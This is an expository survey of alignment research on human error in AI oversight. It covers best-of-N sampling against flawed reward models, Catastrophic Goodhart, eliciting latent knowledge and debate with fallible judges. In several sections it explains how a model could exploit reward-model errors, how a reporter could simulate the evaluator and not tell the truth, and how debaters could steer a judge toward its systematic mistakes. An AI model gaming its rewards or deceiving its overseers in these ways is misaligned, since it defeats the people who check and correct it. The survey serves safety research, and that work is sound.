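Developers often train a *reward model* to predict the overseer's ratings, since people cannot rate everything a system writes. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, another part of its research agenda, names flaws in human judgment and the reward model's failures to generalize as two sources of error in such models. Perfect ratings would remove the errors that come from human judgment, but the reward model could still fail to generalize.

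A common way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling. A base model writes *N* answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger *N* can only help if the scores are perfect, but when they are imperfect it also gives the system more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

For example, suppose 1% of the base model's answers are good, worth 0.9 points each, and the rest are worth 0. The reward model scores them all correctly, except that it gives 1 point to one worthless answer in 10,000.

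| *N* | Chance of returning a good answer, perfect scores | Chance with the flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% |

The flawed reward model works best at about 460 samples, where the chance is 95%. This peak isn't visible in the scores, because the average score of the returned answer keeps rising past it.

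Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's answers (ε = 0.01 in the example), and let *C* measure how rarely the base model produces the answers one would want (100 in the example). For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is at most on the order of

*C* ln(1/ε)/*N* + ε√*N*.

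The first term falls because more samples make a good answer more likely. The ε√*N* comes from rare answers that the reward model overrates. If the base model produces a kind of answer once in *N* times, the reward model can overrate it by ε√*N* while keeping its mean squared error within ε², and *N* samples include at least one such answer about 63% of the time.

Even with the best choice of *N*, the shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best that any method can guarantee is on the order of ε√*C*. Huang and colleagues reach that limit by replacing the final step, the choice of the top-scoring answer, with a more cautious one:

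1. Draw *N* answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average excess over λ, counting answers below it as 0, equals a chosen number β.
3. Draw fresh answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over λ, and return the first one accepted.

In the example, β = 0.005 gives a cutoff of about 0.41. No answer becomes more than about 120 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the system returns one of the overrated answers only 1.2% of the time and a good one almost 99% of the time. A larger *N* doesn't change this. But at β = 0.00001, the method would return only overrated answers. The theoretically best β depends on ε and *C*, which a developer may not know.

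Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems with a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the cautious method, with β tuned, left it roughly unchanged. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The cautious method therefore helped most where the reward model was poor, and many of the other differences were not statistically significant.

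### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often train the model itself to get high scores instead of choosing among samples. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models' outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether this penalty protects against a flawed reward model. In the paper, the score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true usefulness of an answer and *X* is the error.

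The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than *t* points is 1/*t*³. A model could then behave exactly like the base model 99.9% of the time and give an answer overrated by more than 1,000 points the other 0.1% of the time. This raises its average score by at least about one point, and its usefulness hardly changes. Such answers have a base probability of 10^(−9), so the KL divergence is about

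0.001 · ln(0.001/10^(−9)) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013.

If the model uses errors above a million points one time in a million, the gain is the same and the divergence is only about 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its score by any amount with almost no penalty and without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score. If the chance of an error above *t* is instead e^(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the same method produces a divergence of about 1 in both cases.

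When *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can make the optimal model as useful as desired. The reason is easiest to see if *V* and *X* follow the same bell curve. On average, half of any very high score then comes from real usefulness. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score almost always comes from the error alone.

The cautious method of Huang and colleagues does better by in effect penalizing the χ² divergence, which depends on the square of how much likelier each answer has become. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence would be about 500 for the model that uses errors above 1,000 points and about 500,000 for the one that uses errors above a million, so the penalty grows as the model exploits larger errors. This protection depends on the mean squared error being finite, as it is here.

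Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these in 1% of its responses would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They conclude that the KL penalty alone doesn't explain why training on flawed reward models has worked so far, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

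Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the answer's characteristics. In the best-of-*N* example, no score is above 1, so the tails are as light as possible, but the reward model overrates only worthless answers. A sample of 16,000 answers would contain one or two of these overrated answers. Developers who find one can correct the reward model, but UK AISI expects these corrections to leave the errors that are harder to catch, and asks for a theory of what happens when training continues against a reward model that still has them.

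## Honest answers and inferred goals: proposals that set human error aside

Developers can correct a reward model's mistakes only where somebody notices them, and the overseer of a capable AI system may lack the information needed to notice them, even though the system itself may have it. One line of alignment research therefore tries to get a model to report what it has learned about the world. Researchers working on this assumed correct labels and left human error for later. Another line tries to infer what people want from how they behave. Researchers there assumed unlimited data and computation, and found that human error was the whole difficulty.

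### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to the owner. But the footage would also look good if a thief swapped the diamond for a convincing fake.

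To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, and this representation is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second component, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training questions come from simple situations where a human can be confident of the answer. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in situations that no human can judge.

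At least two reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | safe | safe | safe |
| Obvious theft | stolen | stolen | stolen |
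| Swap that the human overlooks in training | stolen | safe | safe |
| Undetectable swap after training | stolen | safe | none |

With perfect labels, the third row never occurs, so the two reporters fit the training data equally well and it is unclear which one training would produce. A single mistake of the kind in that row makes the human simulator fit better. An unpredictable slip does not, because the simulator also fails to predict the mistaken label.

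### Why they postponed labelling errors

Most of the document is about how to break the tie when the labels are perfect, and an appendix deals with errors. Christiano and colleagues give three reasons for this order. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, whereas the tie looked more like a fundamental obstacle. They also expected that a solution would need a new training method, and without knowing the method they couldn't say what data it would need or what "perfect" data would mean. Finally, they argued that a method which favours the honest reporter on perfect data would still favour it on slightly imperfect data. Until we know how much error such a method can tolerate, it's hard to predict whether imperfect labels are an obstacle at all.

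Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they cite, worries more about the labels. He expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the person giving them.

The first two reasons are judgments about research strategy, like those people generally give for solving simplified problems first. The claim about a margin of error is mathematical, and a small calculation shows when it holds.

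### How large the margin is

Suppose the learner picks the reporter with the lowest total of two numbers, the length of its program in bits and the bits needed to correct its answers where they differ from the labels. Suppose also that with error-free labels, the total for the honest reporter (the direct translator) is 100 bits lower than the human simulator's, and that each predictable labelling error adds 10 bits to it. The simulator reproduces these errors, so its total stays the same. After nine errors the honest reporter's total is still 10 bits lower, after ten the totals are equal, and after eleven the learner picks the simulator. The ten-error threshold is the same for a data set of any size, so the tolerable error rate shrinks as the data grow.

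| Labels | Errors the honest reporter survives | As a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | about 10 | 1 in 100 million |

Assuming that each error takes a constant 10 bits is optimistic. Identifying one wrong label among a billion takes about 30 bits, so a 100-bit lead would cover only three errors in a data set of that size.

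The claim is therefore correct for this learner, but the margin for error is a count of wrong labels, not a percentage. The overseer described earlier, who approves every false citation, gets 10% of labels wrong. A billion labels would contain 100 million errors. At 10 bits per error, the honest reporter would need a lead of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

Other learners have different margins. A learner that must fit every label and uses simplicity only to break ties has a margin of zero. One predictable error rules out the honest reporter, just as one wrong label removes the true rule from a version space.

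A learner can also weigh simplicity against the *average* loss per question, as Christiano and colleagues do in their pseudocode. The honest reporter can then tolerate a fixed percentage of predictable errors, however many labels there are. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and the honest reporter's lead in simplicity is worth an average loss of 0.001, that percentage is 0.1%, or one error per 1,000 labels. But this learner may also ignore correct labels if they are rare. If only one training question in 2,000 involves tampering, a reporter that never mentions tampering has an average loss of 0.0005 from those questions. It wins if the simplicity gained by leaving tampering out is worth more than that.

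All of these calculations assume that the learner initially favors the honest reporter over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found no training method that guarantees this, and they describe cases in which the human simulator is the simpler program. In those cases, a learner that favors simple programs picks the simulator even if every label is correct.

### Four proposed remedies

The appendix contains several suggestions for getting within the margin, including a more forgiving loss. Developers could compare the reporter's answer with an alternative and penalize the reporter only if its answer is unambiguously worse, instead of training it to match the human's answer. The honest reporter would then not be penalized for arbitrary choices in how people answer, but it would still be penalized whenever the human was confident and wrong.

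To reduce confident mistakes, developers could train an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. The human might then often decline to judge, which Christiano and colleagues accept as long as the human is still confident in enough cases. For those cases they mention an error rate of one in a billion, or whatever the margin requires, and they don't consider this extraordinary. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would require checking about three billion labels against the truth without finding an error. Combining several raters would not achieve that rate if they shared false beliefs.

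Another option is a learner that needs less data. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate significantly below one in 10,000 is tolerable. At one in 100,000, the data set has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. But some ways of saving data could make the human simulator easier to learn. For example, a reporter that reuses parts of the predictor may also reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues also think the honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases.

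Finally, developers could search for labels that have an unusually large influence on the trained reporter, then re-check or discard them, instead of taking extreme care over every label. This approach suits cases where a few errors determine the outcome. It would probably miss the errors of the overseer who approves every false citation, because those errors are consistent with one another and removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

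### Later work on eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make real progress on solving the problem, or at least on understanding why it is difficult. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* but offered no solution.

Here, an honest answer is the one the AI system considers most probable. The evaluator's mistakes are *learnable* if, on some question, the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and overlooks a random 5% of faults. The best guess about the engineer's verdict on faulty code is still "faulty", so honesty earns the most reward. If the engineer overlooks 60% of faults of one subtle kind, the best guess about the verdict on code with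 those faults becomes "correct", and an honest answer earns less than a dishonest one.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that maximizes expected reward simulates the evaluator. The theorem covers only systems that maximize reward exactly, with no margin of error. It doesn't apply to an honest reporter that loses even one point in a billion, though a learner with a preference for honest reporters might still choose that reporter. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim about a margin.

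A second theorem covers perfect labels. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any optimal system over another may produce the simulator. This formalises the tie, but the title overstates the result. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that does favour some optimal systems, such as those with a certain internal structure, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a method.

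Researchers have begun testing elicitation methods on language models that withhold information, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

### The easy goal inference problem

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring a person's goals, in the form of a reward function, from their actions. An AI system could then pursue those goals, perhaps more skilfully than the person does.

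In a post about this approach, Christiano describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

More accurate predictions do not help, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. A system that follows the table will do exactly as well as the person, mistakes included. To do better, it has to distinguish mistakes from other actions, and the table doesn't mark them. The model of human error is therefore, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". In a narrow task like driving from one place to another, people act rationally enough for a simple error model to work. He doubts that such a model would be enough for designing a city or running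 a company.

Most of this difficulty would disappear if the person never erred. Some ambiguity would remain, but researchers could resolve the part that matters by observing the person in enough different environments. Eliciting latent knowledge, by contrast, is still a hard problem even with perfect labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related impossibility result. They describe a person by a goal and a *planner*, which turns any goal into behaviour and so contains all of the person's biases. Take the rater who approves answers with false citations. All of the following people would behave identically:

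- someone who wants accurate answers but never checks citations
- someone who wants impressive references, real or not, and judges them perfectly
- someone who wants nothing and approves such answers by reflex
- someone who wants *inaccurate* answers, but who always acts as the first person would if they had the opposite goal

For any goal, some planner produces the observed behaviour. So whatever policy an AI system follows, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy under some goal that fits the observations.

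Preferring simple explanations, the usual response to such results, doesn't help here. Once the behaviour is known, "they want whatever they do" and "they do it by reflex" each take only a short program to write down. The last explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the first. The first explanation has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore more complex than the degenerate explanations, though they don't prove this part. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

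An algorithm designed for people who never make mistakes picks the second explanation. It makes the same error as the learner in the first section, which adopted the rule that treats false citations as genuine.

### Slightly wrong models of people

In practice, researchers assume some model of how choices depend on goals. In one common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β*Q*). Here *Q* is the value of the action, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

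Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens if the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

A wrong β does no harm, because the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. So the learner doesn't need to know how noisy the person's choices are, provided the noise has the assumed form. But the learner also has to assume how much the person discounts future rewards, and if that number is even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5. The same is true for errors in the assumed effects of actions.

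An example adapted from their appendix shows why. A person can go straight to a destination or take a detour with two legs. They go straight, which is worth 5 points more to them. They value a reward one step away at 98% of an immediate one, but the learner assumes 99%. Another reward function matches the true one except that it adds 990 points to the first leg of the detour and subtracts 1,000 from the second. At 99% the two changes cancel, so this function explains the person's choice as well as the true one does. At the person's actual 98%, the second change is worth −980, so the detour gains 10 points and beats the direct route by 5.

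This requires implausibly large rewards that almost cancel. With changes a tenth as large, the detour would gain only 1 point and the ranking would be correct. Skalse and Abate note that their definition concerns the worst case, and that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward function is still included.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a tiny deviation from the assumed model that ruins the inference, but it has to affect exactly the actions that appear in the data. They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

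(2/*c*) · *D*,

where *D* is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. The constant *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, a model of human behaviour that is ten times better gives a bound that is ten times lower. In simulations and with real human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

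The two results differ mainly in their assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out the detour example, where many fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that there is rarely a single best fit in practice. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite ways.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

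According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers try to improve models of people by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Lang and Forré, focuses on one source of error, people's false beliefs about what the AI system did.

One example is an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good ratings. If the developers know what an evaluator believed, they can treat a good rating as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

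Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that the evaluator's rating is a weighted sum,

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

If the developers know what the evaluator believes, each rating gives them a linear equation for the unknown values. Suppose the hand in a video only hovers near the ball, but the evaluator believes it grasped the ball and gives 10 points. The equation shows that grasping is worth 10 points. If the evaluator always mistakes hovering for grasping from that angle, no video shot from it provides information about the value of hovering. A video from the side, where the evaluator recognises hovering and gives 0 points, supplies the missing equation. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the value of everything the AI system might do.

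The belief model has to come from a source other than the ratings, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a more general model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They propose building such models from large AI models, but haven't tested this.

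Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a simpler idea, motivated by the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They told the model in words how reliable the evaluator of each training example was, and after training they asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the simulated evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. After training, they set the suggestibility to zero, a level the model had never seen.

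The rate of wrongly agreeing with the user was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, and accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. Shuffling the descriptions at random brought no improvement, so their content mattered. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with users. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, the method raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the model's 82.0% before any training on slanted text.

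Harris and colleagues built the flaws into the feedback themselves, so they could describe those flaws accurately. A developer who doesn't know that an overseer never opens the citations couldn't describe that flaw in the prompt.

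## Debate with a judge who makes mistakes

A developer may not know that an overseer never opens the citations, but another AI system might, and could tell the overseer which one to open. Debate is meant to give it a reason to do so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's false statements. Most of the theory assumes that the judge is right about the simple questions that debates end on.

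### One question for a long computation

Suppose Alice claims there are exactly 25 primes from 1 to 100. The judge could check all hundred numbers, but Irving and colleagues describe a shortcut. Alice says how many primes there are in each half of the range, Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong, and she splits that half again. After at most seven splits, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's count for a range is wrong, her count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Bob can pick a half with a wrong count at every split.

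Debate is a way to check a large computation without carrying out all of it, where the computation consults a human at its endpoints. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm that decides whether a simple statement is true. They show that debate with perfect play can then answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The theorem doesn't cover a judge who sometimes departs from this algorithm.

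Now suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about the other 99 numbers. Bob can beat an honest Alice every time by steering the debate to 91. If Alice claims 26 primes and counts 91 as one of them, she wins whichever number Bob picks. So a judge who is right about 99% of the numbers gives the wrong verdict in every debate. Random errors do far less harm, because a judge who errs at random on 1% of questions makes an honest Alice lose only 1% of debates.

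A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how debaters can find a judge's weak points. Their judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9.

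Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Irving and colleagues thought that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit how well debate works, but they left open whether people reach that level. They suggested training and majority votes among judges as possible remedies.

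The problem can also arise without debate. Irving later pointed out that systematic bias can spoil the full computation before anyone tries to shorten it. A judge who checked all hundred numbers would also count 26 primes.

### Judges who answer unpredictably

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the judge's answers vary randomly. The judge answers each question "yes" with some probability, independently each time it is asked. The result of the whole computation counts as "yes" if it would come out "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and as "no" if it would come out "yes" less than one third of the time.

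Small misstatements can add up in this setting. Alice might misstate the probability of a "yes" by a tenth of a percentage point at each of 1,000 steps. No single misstatement would stand out, but together they could reverse the result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. If *H* is the human and *H*′ is any other source of answers, then on every input

|Pr[yes with *H*] − Pr[yes with *H*′]| < *K* · (largest difference between *H* and *H*′ on any question).

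Suppose a computation returns "yes" only if the human approves all of 1,000 steps. If the chance of approval at each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of a "yes" falls from 100% to 37%. A change of 0.1 percentage points has moved the result by 63, so *K* must be more than 600. If the computation instead takes the majority of 1,000 answers, and each is "yes" with probability 70%, the result hardly changes until that probability gets close to 50%, so a *K* of 5 is enough.

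The debate goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the human would say "yes" at this step.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum determines the answer, so neither can control it alone.
3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.
4. If he does, people answer that one question many times, and Alice loses if their answers don't match her probability closely enough.

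A closer match takes more answers to check, so the number of human judgments grows with *K*². For a computation of *T* steps, debate saves work only if *K* is well below √*T*. Majority voting over 1,000 answers meets this condition, but the computation that needs every step approved does not. The constants are far from practical. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A true claim then wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

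This theorem covers random error by treating the human's own probabilities as the standard of correctness. If 95% of raters approve a false citation, Alice is right to state 95%, and the debate favours approval. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the judge were wrong on an arbitrary but limited set of questions (adversarial noise), or gave arbitrary answers on a randomly selected set (which resembles bounded noise).

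### Arguments that depend on every part

A debate can also fail because Bob cannot find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, but there is no known efficient method for finding its factors, so he can't tell which range to challenge. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

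*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task to estimating the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true. Alice then has to choose one that he has over- or underestimated. In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice can't identify the false claim either, the one she picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be only 10 points too low and she will earn very little.

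But Bob could give the same probabilities if all ten claims were true, and an honest Alice would again find him only 10 points off. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to reject both. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend on every part being right. The formal condition, *ρ-stability*, is that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

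An argument that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. For a more stable one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. One sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. To cast doubt on this conclusion, Bob has to assign much lower probabilities to true claims, and Alice can profit from pointing that out. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects it.)

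Debate needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. Without a stable argument, a true claim loses, but Bob can still beat false claims on average. However, with ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice only 1/4,096 of a point per debate, and Bob needs enough computation to keep a dishonest Alice's gains below that.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Bob objects and wins. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate without knowing which subclaims are false, and the debate continues on that one.

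Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her. If the majority is really against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has more than a one in four chance of finding a false one by drawing a claim at random. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, a single false claim may reverse the majority. Bob's chance of drawing it would be only one in 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

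If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, the full computation has 970,299 endpoints, but each debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates, with one human judgment each, catch it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no protocol limited to asking the human questions can work with substantially fewer judgments. Their proof, like the one for prover-estimator debate, assumes that the human is right.

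If the judge sometimes makes mistakes and Bob can choose the path, one misjudged endpoint could let him beat an honest Alice every time, as with 91. The calculation here therefore assumes that a trusted program draws the path at random. With a perfect judge, a lying Alice is then caught on at least 1.6% of draws. If the judge is wrong on up to 0.5% of the questions drawn, an honest Alice loses at most 0.5% of debates and a lying one loses at least 1.1%, so counting losses over many debates can tell them apart. If the judge may be wrong on 1%, an honest Alice could lose more often than a lying one. The tolerable error rate is about half of 1/ρ^*d* for *d* levels, so here it shrinks by a factor of four with each level.

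*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that has a similar margin but no second debater. It applies to computations whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human's answers change. A single AI system commits to a list of all the questions and answers, proves that its result follows from the list, and then reveals random entries for a human to check. For ε = 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a list with more than 1% wrong answers. If the human is wrong on 0.4% of the questions, that leaves a margin of only 0.6% for the AI system's false answers. Random checks are not enough when the result depends on every answer, because a checker would have to verify all of them.

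*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly accounts for human mistakes. A person asks one AI model for support and accepts its answer only after a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Users of the method must supply limits on both rates.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

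In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, proposed a way to handle systematic errors in unknown places. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts from an assumption about the human *H*:

Pr[*H* is wrong about *x*] ≤ ε, with *x* drawn from a distribution of questions μ.

The judge's errors may follow any pattern, so the noise in the judge's answers is adversarial. A new rule in the debate lets Bob mark a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds under every such replacement.

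In the primes example, let μ give each of the hundred numbers equal weight and let ε be 1%. The judge is wrong only about 91, and Bob may reverse one answer.

| Alice's claim | Correct? | Ordinary debate | With Bob's new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 25 primes | yes | loses at 91 | loses |
| Exactly 26 primes | no | wins | loses, because Bob corrects 91 |
| At most 26 primes | yes | wins | loses, because Bob calls another number prime |
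| At most 27 primes | yes | wins | wins |

The rule blocks false claims because Bob is allowed to make the change that corrects all of the judge's mistakes. A claim that survives every permitted change also survives that one, so it is true. But some true claims also lose. The judge's errors may already have moved the count by one, and Bob can move it by one more, so a claim needs a margin of two to be sure of winning.

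Bob cannot write out a list that covers every possible question, so the UK AISI post suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the question. Cliff says whether a given question is marked, and returns to the saved state after each reply so that his replies can't change during the debate. Before the debate, a program draws random questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many.

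This requires Cliff to work out a lot in advance. Irving considered building up the marked set gradually during the debate but didn't see how, because different parts of an argument may rely on the same question. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, leaves open whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

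### Which questions the error rate refers to

An error rate of 1% means little unless we specify the distribution of questions, and Irving names two candidates. The *natural distribution* might consist of questions that people normally face. The *induced distribution* consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two can be very different, because debaters trained to win may learn to steer toward strange questions that rarely come up otherwise. A judge who is wrong about one natural question in 1,000 could be wrong in every debate if the debates all ended on the kind of question that judge gets wrong.

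Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, but they may not know the natural one. For both, the limit on the judge's errors is an assumption. With the induced distribution, it must also hold for questions the debaters may have chosen because the judge gets them wrong. Experts could check a sample of these questions, but further training could change the questions and make the result outdated.

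In the comments on the UK AISI post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that more experts with more time could sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε if μ were known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing". This method finds the largest ε that leaves the system useful, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

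Dai also doubted that arguments about hard questions could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and spreading μ evenly over all programs. The answers relevant to one program would be a tiny share of the total, so Bob could overwrite all of those answers. Alice could win only if she could settle the question without the oracle.

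The primes show the same effect. If μ covers the numbers up to a million, 1% of them is 10,000 numbers, so Bob can reverse his answer on every number from 1 to 100. Even the claim "at most 27 primes" then loses. Giving Bob less power wouldn't be safe, because a judge who is right about 99% of the numbers up to a million might be wrong about all of the first hundred. The assumption is too weak to support a conclusion about so narrow a topic. Limiting the distribution to that topic would allow more claims to win, but someone would have to show that the judge is reliable on it.

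Arguments also tend to have at least one step on which everything else depends. In UK AISI's example, an AI system first spells out what a vague question means and then collects evidence. If the judge accepts a wrong interpretation, more evidence won't repair the conclusion. UK AISI asks in its agenda whether deliberate mistakes at such steps are easier to prevent than accidental ones, since a protocol that only had to stop deliberate mistakes might need less stability.

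### Failures that a model can place

Even after successful training, an AI system will give some wrong answers. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and other researchers founded in 2026, wants to prove that, given enough training and data, methods such as debate reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. It expects to rely on assumptions about training that may not strictly hold. Its founding statement is a research plan and does not include a new protocol for fallible judges.

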